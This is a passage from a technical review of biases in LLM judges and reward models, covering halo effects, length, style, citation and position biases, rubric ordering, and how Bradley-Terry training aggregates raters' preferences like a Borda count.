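Zhu (2026) shows a similar problem with reliability statistics in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Feuer and colleagues had used Cronbach's alpha, which is high when items meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. Zhu studied KR-20, a version for pass/fail items. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct marks were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones.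 Anyone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given the same rating to a judge that made no mistakes.

Alpha depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised alpha from 0.01 to 0.68 just by increasing those differences. Errors that a judge repeats across the items of one answer can also raise alpha, so a judge that blurs its criteria may look more reliable. Feuer and colleagues compared their judges on the same benchmark, which removes the effect of the answers, but a higher alpha still doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge. Zhu recommends also computing alpha on correct marks and reporting the two values side by side. The same check would show how much of a 0.93 correlation comes from the judge.

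### The halo effect

Psychologists call this kind of blurring the halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike described it in army officers' ratings of their men, where scores for separate qualities such as intelligence and physique correlated more strongly than seemed plausible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites this work as one reason researchers recommend judging criteria separately.

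*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines a halo as correlation among a rater's scores beyond what true ability explains. Correlation alone isn't enough, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. The study fits a statistical model of how good each essay is, how harsh each judge is and how difficult each criterion is, then checks whether the remaining errors on different criteria go in the same direction. Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

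In an initial comparison, the judges appeared to have at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the humans had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli compared judges and humans on the same instruments, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and also found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

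Criteria can interfere with one another when they share a prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed only the order of the criteria in a prompt and found significant effects on scores in 58 of 60 tests. In the worst case, the average score on one criterion moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues warn that every added criterion creates more opportunities for such interference. Going from five criteria to 20 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190.

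Vague or missing definitions may also make it hard for judges to keep criteria separate. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, report research in which LLM judges confused fluency with relevance and relied on their own interpretations instead of the definitions they received. But they also found that, of three studies that asked judges to rate fluency on the same summarisation benchmark, only one used the benchmark's definition. Another wrote its own, and the third gave none.

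The most direct test for a halo is to change one quality of a response and leave the rest alone. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being measured, and change when a small edit alters it. If someone replaces 95°C with 80°C in the pasta answer, the accuracy score should fall and the tone score should stay the same.

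A halo effect can make even a well-designed aggregation rule fail. Suppose a rubric has an accuracy gate to stop friendly but wrong answers from winning. If an answer's friendly tone leads the judge to mark it as accurate when it is wrong, it passes, and the recorded scores show no conflict between accuracy and tone.

### Judges on conflicting criteria

To test whether judges can keep criteria separate, researchers need pairs of responses on which people agree that the criteria conflict. *Multi-Crit* has 425 prompts with images, each with two responses. Annotators compared the responses on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy, creativity or efficiency, and the benchmark kept only the judgments on which they largely agreed. The criteria conflict in 69% of the open-ended prompts and 87% of the reasoning prompts. The researchers selected for conflicts and discarded pairs on which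 three strong judges had all preferred the same response, so these rates don't show how often criteria conflict in ordinary responses.

The researchers tested 25 multimodal models, also one criterion at a time, and used three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Best score, open-ended | Best score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | Prompts on which the judge is right on every criterion | 32.8% (o4-mini) | 53.2% (o4-mini) |
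| Trade-off sensitivity | Prompts with a conflict on which the judge doesn't pick the same response on every criterion | 66.5% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 84.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Conflict matching rate | Pairs of conflicting criteria on which the judge is right about both | 44.9% (GPT-4o) | 65.8% (o4-mini) |

The first measure makes the judges look worse at handling several criteria than they are. Prompts have about 3.3 criteria on average, so a judge that is right 70% of the time on each, with independent errors, would be right on all of them only about 30% of the time, close to o4-mini's result on open-ended prompts. The second measure makes judges look better than they are because guessing can score well on it. A judge that flipped a coin for each of three criteria would score 75%, more than any model scored on open-ended prompts.

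The conflict matching rate is a better sign of a halo effect when compared with the judge's ordinary accuracy. If errors on different criteria were independent, the rate would be roughly the square of that accuracy. A judge that tends to favour the same response on every criterion will have a lower rate than this.

| Judge and task | Accuracy per criterion | Expected matching rate | Actual matching rate |
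|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% | 65% | 65.8% |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7% | 49% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5, open-ended | 68.5% | 47% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open-ended | 54.4% | 30% | 17.3% |
| UnifiedReward-7B, open-ended | 55.2% | 30% | 8.4% |

The expected rates are approximate because the accuracy figures include prompts without conflicts. Still, o4-mini shows no sign of a halo effect on reasoning tasks and only a modest one on open-ended tasks, while the two small models show a strong one. The models judged each criterion in a separate call, so a shared prompt can't be the cause. A judge may form an overall preference whenever it sees two responses, regardless of which criterion the prompt names.

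Training on overall preferences could strengthen this habit. UnifiedReward-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further as a judge, matched conflicts only half as often as the original. But R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, did slightly better than the original on open-ended prompts, at 20.4%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current judges.

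### Drift towards what most people prefer

A judge's overall preference may come from its training. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested this with 10,794 pairs of chatbot responses on creative and everyday topics. For most pairs, a user had chosen the winner. GPT-4o wrote two sets of criteria for each pair, one favouring the first response and one favouring the second. A judge then received one set and had to pick the response that fitted it better. A judge that used only the criteria should do equally well whether they favoured the user's choice or the other response.

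| Judge | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the other response | Same, with some criteria replaced by opposing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 74.3% |
| Reward model with 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

When the criteria opposed the user's choice, GPT-4.1 made about two and a half times as many errors and Gemini-2.5-Pro more than three times as many. Jia and colleagues conclude that the models learned the crowd's preferences during training and keep reverting to them despite explicit instructions.

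Another possibility is that GPT-4o wrote weaker criteria for the responses that users had rejected, perhaps because those responses had fewer strengths. The last row of the table is evidence against this. It shows a small model that Jia and colleagues trained to apply stated criteria. Its accuracy was almost the same in both directions, so the criteria contained enough information to identify the right response. But the small model had learned from other criteria written by GPT-4o, so it may also have picked up GPT-4o's habits of phrasing.

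The last column has to be read differently because each list contained criteria that favoured both responses. The researchers treated all criteria as equally important and counted the response favoured by the majority as correct. A judge that chose the other response because it gave a minority criterion more weight would be marked wrong, even if it had read everything properly. GPT-4.1's drop to 72.1% therefore combines drift with disagreement over the trade-off, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

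### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

An obvious remedy for blurring is to ask about each criterion in its own call. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with three inexpensive models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their study mainly compared LLM judges with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Because decision models read a whole rubric at once, the researchers ran the LLM judges both with the whole rubric in one call and with one criterion per call. The judges returned a separate verdict on each criterion in both modes, so neither mode used implicit aggregation.

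The judges gave about 5,000 verdicts in each mode, on nine sets of responses ranging from chemistry answers to dialogue. This allowed 27 comparisons of accuracy against human labels. The two modes were within five percentage points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. In the other four, reading the whole rubric raised accuracy on essays by English learners by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, but lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gains on essays remained significant in the main test. Both judges had marked the essays too harshly, and the whole rubric made them more lenient, so those gains may have little to do with separating criteria.

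Individual verdicts changed more than accuracy did:

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between modes | Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric run was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The repeat covered only about a tenth of the responses, but on those the modes also differed more than a rerun did, by 3.5 to 10.3 points. The choice of mode therefore affects which responses pass a criterion, even when the overall error rate stays about the same. The runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain some of the difference.

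These results and Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls halved the halo can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Removing a shared impression makes errors on different criteria less alike, but not necessarily rarer. A shared impression can even improve accuracy when the qualities tend to occur together, because evidence about one is also evidence about the others.

The human labels may also show a halo effect. In HelpSteer2, the source of the assistant replies, human ratings of correctness correlate at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. A judge that lets helpfulness influence its correctness score might match those labels better than one that correctly keeps the two apart, so accuracy against human labels is a poor test of whether a judge separates its criteria.

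Judging one criterion at a time took Rao and Callison-Burch 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost came from the reasoning and explanations that the judges wrote in either mode. The extra expense is easiest to justify when a single criterion can decide the outcome, such as a safety gate, because a favourable overall impression could otherwise lead the judge to pass an unsafe response.

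## How length, style and position enter the verdict

The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to ignore the length and order of the answers, but both can still affect the judge's verdict. Formatting, tone and other features that many rubrics don't cover can affect it too. Researchers usually call these effects biases, but they aren't necessarily errors, since a longer answer is sometimes better because of what it adds.

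### Three roles and their tests

A feature such as length can be an unstated criterion with its own weight. In the logistic model for fitted weights, it adds a term:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k} w_k d_k + \lambda \ell\Big)$$

The other terms are as before, and A is the response shown first. The new term multiplies the difference in length, $\ell$, by the weight of length itself, $\lambda$. An analyst can test for this weight by changing only the length. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes how to do this with pairs in which one response is known to be better. GPT-4o makes only the worse response about 50% longer by restating its points without adding facts. If the judge then picks the worse response more often, length has some influence.

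Length might influence the verdict through a stated criterion by acting as a proxy for it. Complete answers tend to be long, so a judge might give a padded answer a higher completeness score even though it contains nothing new. In the formula, padding then changes the criterion difference $d_k$ while $\lambda$ stays at zero. The analyst can check this by comparing the judge's criterion scores before and after padding. If the completeness score rises, length is a proxy, but if the overall verdict changes and no criterion score does, length has its own weight.

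A feature can also act as a tie-breaker, which matters only when the other criteria balance. An analyst can test for this by making the same edit to pairs of responses with small, medium and large differences in quality. A heavily weighted feature can change the verdict even when the difference is large, but a tie-breaker has no effect once either response is ahead. A feature with a very small weight is hard to distinguish from a tie-breaker because it can change the verdict only when the difference is very small.

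### Length control in AlpacaEval

The best-known correction for length comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The paper showed how easily length could change the results. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

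Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is now the baseline model, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$. The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general quality, and the last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. In the middle term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, $\phi_{m,b}$ is the fitted weight of length, and the function $\tanh$ levels off, so that each additional word matters less. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers had the same length.

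With this correction, the range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote much shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. A more basic problem is that the correction doesn't account for what the extra text contains. A judge that prefers detailed answers for their information gets the same kind of correction as one that prefers padding.

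### Added information and mere bulk

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of information by having GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered versions. Answers that repeated the original text three times lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers with more relevant detail did better than the originals, and concise ones did worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the information it adds. However, a text that repeats itself three times is obviously defective, so the repetition test reveals little about fluent padding.

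Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how judges respond to fluent padding, using 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table compares this score with the correlation between length and verdict that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured for the same judges on ordinary MT-Bench answers.

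| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Three judges favoured padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. Its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, so it may not have a real preference for brevity. Soumik also cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of those pairs, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing content. Soumik didn't report whether padding raised the judges' completeness scores, so length could have served as a proxy for completeness or counted separately in the verdict.

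The correlations in the last column seem to contradict these results. Norman and colleagues found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that length bias was now small, at least with the single prompt they used. But a correlation on ordinary answers can hide a preference for padding. If the longer answers in a dataset are often worse in other ways, the scores of a judge that favours both length and quality may show no correlation with length. Controlled padding is therefore the better test, although Soumik's results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

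Extra information can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was worse in 32% of the pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time overall. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance. Together, these results imply that the judges got most of the misleading pairs wrong. A judge that favors more informative answers could pass a padding test, because padding adds no information, and still choose a detailed answer that contradicts the image.

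Whether length predicts the better answer also depends on how the answers were labelled. Cao and colleagues measured how often a dataset's labels favoured the more verbose response in a pair. Verbosity was associated with preferred responses in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, and with rejected responses in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria. Rewarding length would therefore raise a judge's agreement with the labels on Nectar and lower it on PPE Best-of-K. The Nectar result may partly reflect the labelling model's own bias toward length.

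### Style and correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges on Arena-Hard Auto for an overall preference and preferences on five criteria, without saying which criteria mattered most. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

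| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. They base this on correlations between models' total scores, which don't measure how much weight the judges gave each criterion and could also come from a halo effect. The correlation for style is 0.999, so the judges may simply have interpreted "style" as general quality.

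Their second experiment is stronger because it changed the answers. They altered all of one model's answers in the same way, then measured how far its benchmark score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%, though the rewriting model had instructions to keep every factual claim. The edits weren't equally large, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and an altered fact may take up only a few words. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have missed many of the errors. If so, giving correctness more weight wouldn't fix the problem.

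*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that, among deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical errors. Rating several dimensions separately significantly improved LLM judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

More recent studies vary only the presentation of the same content. Soumik tested judges on the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. On the same scale as the padding scores, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting affected every judge more than position did, and it affected Claude Sonnet 4 much more than length did.

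Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, introduced SciStyleBench, which contains 600 scientific ideas in 15 versions each. Some versions keep the idea and make the text wordier, grander or more confident, while others weaken or improve the idea itself. Two annotators checked 320 rewrites and found that 93.1% preserved the substance. Four general-purpose judges produced these averages:

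| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style bias index | Average change in score between a neutral paraphrase and a restyled version | 0.566 |
| Substance recognition rate | Share of pairs where the stronger idea scores higher | 50.4% |
| Adversarial win rate | Share of pairs where a strong, plain idea beats a weak, embellished one | 55.4% |

The index ignores the direction of a change, so random variation in the scores also raises it. A low value isn't necessarily good either, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would have a style bias of zero. One specialised reviewing model came close to this, with a low index and a substance recognition rate of zero.

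Rewriting changed clarity scores most, by an average of 1.19 points, followed by feasibility scores at 0.70. The change in clarity may be legitimate, because rewriting can make a text easier or harder to follow. But a more confident tone doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out. The judges apparently used style as a proxy for feasibility, and explicit aggregation would carry that error into the total.

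Ji and colleagues found that restyling the ideas also changed 4.6% of a judge's top five and 15.9% of its top 30. Prompting judges to consider the influence of style before scoring barely helped. A small model trained to identify stylistic effects and warn the judge about them raised the adversarial win rate from 55.4% to 89.9%, but lowered the style bias index only from 0.566 to 0.501.

### Citations as a tie-breaker

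Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, varied citations in pairs with different gaps in quality, which comes close to testing whether citations act as a tie-breaker. They started with 200 pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels and other signs of citation to one answer in each pair. The correct verdict was always a tie, but GPT-5.5 picked the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length didn't explain the effect, and source labels alone produced one of the strongest preferences.

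When one answer was right and the other wrong, the judges still chose the right one at least 93% of the time. Citations therefore had a large effect when the answers were equivalent and little effect when one was clearly more correct. Judges would behave this way if they used citations as a tie-breaker or gave them a modest weight.

The strictest prompts telling judges to ignore citations stopped worse answers with citations from winning, but they also made judges declare ties when one answer omitted a necessary step in the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. Zhao and colleagues got better results with two model calls. The first converts both answers to a neutral format that keeps their reasoning and omissions but removes the citation style, and the second compares the converted answers. This method picked the more complete answer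 in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

Judges' explanations are an unreliable guide to these effects, because a feature can influence a verdict without being mentioned. When a cited answer won in that study, the explanation nearly always mentioned its sources. But in *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled responses as new or old, or as written by a human or an LLM. The judges favoured responses labelled "new" or "human", yet none of their explanations mentioned the labels, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

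### The order of the responses

Position is the easiest feature to test because swapping two responses changes neither of them. Norman and colleagues presented MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, so newer judges can still have position bias. Repeating a question with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated questions despite gaps of more than 10 points.

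Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, possibly because the test showed each judge two identical responses, which are easy to recognise as a tie. Position has more room to affect the verdict when the responses differ but are similar in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested judges on responses with similar average scores and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17.

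*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises research by Shi and colleagues, which found that position bias is strongest when the gap in quality is small. The logistic model explains why. Suppose the two judges from the earlier pasta example now also lean towards the first response, with $b = 0.3$. A third judge has the same lean and gives accuracy a weight of 2.0, explanation 1.3 and friendly tone 0.6. For this judge, the curt answer's total from the criteria is $2.0 - 1.3 - 0.6 = +0.1$, which is nearly a tie.

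| Judge | Total for the curt answer | Chance it wins when shown first | Chance it wins when shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | +0.8 | 75% | 62% |
| Judge 2 | −0.8 | 38% | 25% |
| Judge 3 | +0.1 | 60% | 45% |

Position changes the probabilities for all three judges, but it changes the likelier winner only for Judge 3. The likelier winner changes whenever the total from the criteria is smaller than the position term. If Judge 3 always returned its likelier verdict, it would pick whichever answer came first, like the position-locked judges in TradeoffBench.

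The usual remedy is order swapping, in which the judge compares the responses twice, in opposite orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie. Judge 3's verdict would then be a tie. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the probabilities from both orders instead. The curt answer would get 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and the friendly one 0.95, so the curt answer would win. If the position term is the same in both orders, adding the probabilities always picks the response that the criteria favour. But it also picks a winner when the lead is only 0.1, which a small change in the weights could reverse.

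Swapping can also discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, Soumik found that swapping lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%. When a judge picks the better response in only one of the two orders, a single run is right half the time on average, but swapping always produces a tie, which LLMBar counts as wrong. On MT-Bench, where human raters sometimes call a tie, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%.

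### The order within a rubric

Scoring one response at a time removes the effect of response order, but the order of the rubric can still matter. Changing the order of the criteria can shift scores, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* showed, and so can changing the order of the score options. The researchers gave six judges descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5, arranged so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no such preference.

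Reordering the options in the rubric changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several orders reduces the effect, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. Swapping the responses in a pairwise comparison can't correct for the effect, because the rubric's options stay in the same order.

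### Preferences that people share

People also like detail and clear presentation, so a judge that rewards them isn't always wrong. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length and style uncontrolled because people in their data had similar preferences. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a user asks why a second batch of pancakes browns faster. One response explains briefly that the pan is already hot. The other also covers leftover batter, oil and the type of pan, and the benchmark's label favours it. All 21 judges found its explanation deeper. A correction for length might also remove the credit for that depth.

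A judge can exaggerate a preference that people share. In Soumik's study, two people preferred the markdown version of the same content 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but a difference of up to 40 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Developers can also exploit a judge's preferences. Dubois and colleagues note that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could gain from these biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

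I think the best test of whether a feature should affect the verdict is whether the rubric's owner would accept it as a written criterion with the weight it has in practice. Someone grading research reports might well give credit for citations that let a reader check the claims, but not for source labels that add no support. Someone grading customer service replies might accept a large penalty for sarcasm. Nobody would accept "appears first" as a criterion, so position effects are errors even when they decide only close cases.

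## How reward models learn trade-offs from preference data

A reward model trained on preference data learns an unwritten rule for combining criteria. The rule depends on which response labellers chose in each pair and on how training fits scores to those choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers response $y_A$ to response $y_B$ is

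$$\Pr(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the regressions for LLM judges, so a lead of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of this loss over all the labelled pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

$y^+$ is the response the rater chose and $y^-$ is the other one. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

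Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and friendliness. When only accuracy differs, raters choose the accurate response 88% of the time, and when only friendliness differs, they choose the friendly one 73% of the time. A reward model fits these choices best by giving 2 points for accuracy and 1 for friendliness. When the two conflict, the accurate response scores 1 point higher. The model weights accuracy twice as heavily as friendliness, although nobody asked raters to compare them.

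This exchange rate depends on what raters notice as well as what they value. If half of them don't check the facts and choose at random when only accuracy differs, the accurate response wins 69% of those comparisons. The advantage for accuracy falls to 0.8 points, less than the 1 point for friendliness. The model then scores friendly answers with errors above accurate but less friendly ones, even though the raters' values haven't changed.

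### What a label leaves out

A preference label records which response a rater chose but not why. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. One rater might care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to a doctor, and a third about not causing anxiety. Each would prefer a different answer, but the dataset would contain only their choices.

Labels also don't record how much better the winner was. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that some datasets convert ratings on a five-point scale into pairs. A pair rated 5 and 1 then gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

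Because the reason is missing, training gives credit to every difference between the two responses. If the score is a weighted sum of attributes, one label changes the weight of attribute $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(1-p)\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the chosen response's lead on that attribute, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose all the weights start at zero and a rater picks the curt, correct pasta answer over the friendly one with the error. The weight for accuracy rises, and the weights for explanation and friendliness fall by the same amount. The rater may have liked both of those qualities. Only other pairs, such as ones in which both answers are correct, can undo the mistake.

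### Raters with different priorities

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was using, or a passing mood.

Suppose raters compare three responses, X, Y and Z, that differ in accuracy and warmth. Accuracy matters most to 55% of raters, who rank the responses X, Y, Z, from most to least accurate. Warmth matters most to the other 45%, who rank them Y, Z, X, from warmest to coldest. The reward model's training data includes labels from both groups but doesn't record which group each label came from.

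| Response | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Y | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Z | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A reward model can give response Y the highest score even when a majority of people prefer X to Y and a majority prefer X to Z. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning always ranks responses by their average share of wins, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. In this example, 100 voters could give Y 145 points, X 110 and Z 45.

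The proof is short if we leave out a small technical term that keeps the scores finite. At the best fit, no change to any single score can reduce the loss, which requires that for every response $a$

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ and the right side is the number it actually gets. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total wins.

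The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters prefer Y to X, but only 45% do. No three scores could match all the data. Raters prefer X to Y as often as they prefer X to Z, so Y and Z would need equal scores, but every rater prefers Y to Z.

Including Z changes which response wins, even though Z is worse than Y on both criteria. Without Z, X would win by 55% to 45%. Whether the reward model favors accuracy or warmth therefore depends partly on which inferior responses are in the dataset.

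### When the result applies

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any response. Changing how often each pair appears can change the winner. In the example, X would overtake Y if X–Y comparisons appeared more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs.

Real datasets also rarely have many raters comparing the same responses. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) used two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, in which users rated the answers to their own prompts. In such datasets, raters' different priorities affect the same score only when the network treats similar prompts and responses alike. The theorem roughly describes what happens in that case, but it doesn't predict exact scores.

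*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result. If a single evaluator labels each comparison, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. But those wins depend on the recorded labels, which may not match what most raters prefer. If a different randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs in the example, X wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, while Y wins both 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, each response wins once.

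### Is the Borda count a bad rule?

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers several objections to the Borda count. The most familiar is that it can reject a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to every alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Blue is the first choice of three, but red wins because nobody ranks it last, an outcome the paper calls counterintuitive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. This could matter for language models, which often produce many similar responses to one prompt.

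Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour X pretended to rank Y last, X would have the highest Borda count, at 55%, followed by Z at 50% and Y at 45%. The model would learn to favour X, as those raters want, but it would also learn to prefer Z to Y, although no rater actually does.

The majority's choice isn't always the best one. Y is the first or second choice of every rater, while X is the last choice of 45%. Y is the better compromise if X's supporters like Y almost as much and the other raters intensely dislike X. But if X's supporters care a great deal and the others hardly mind, X is better. The labels are identical in both cases, so they can't distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to raters from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

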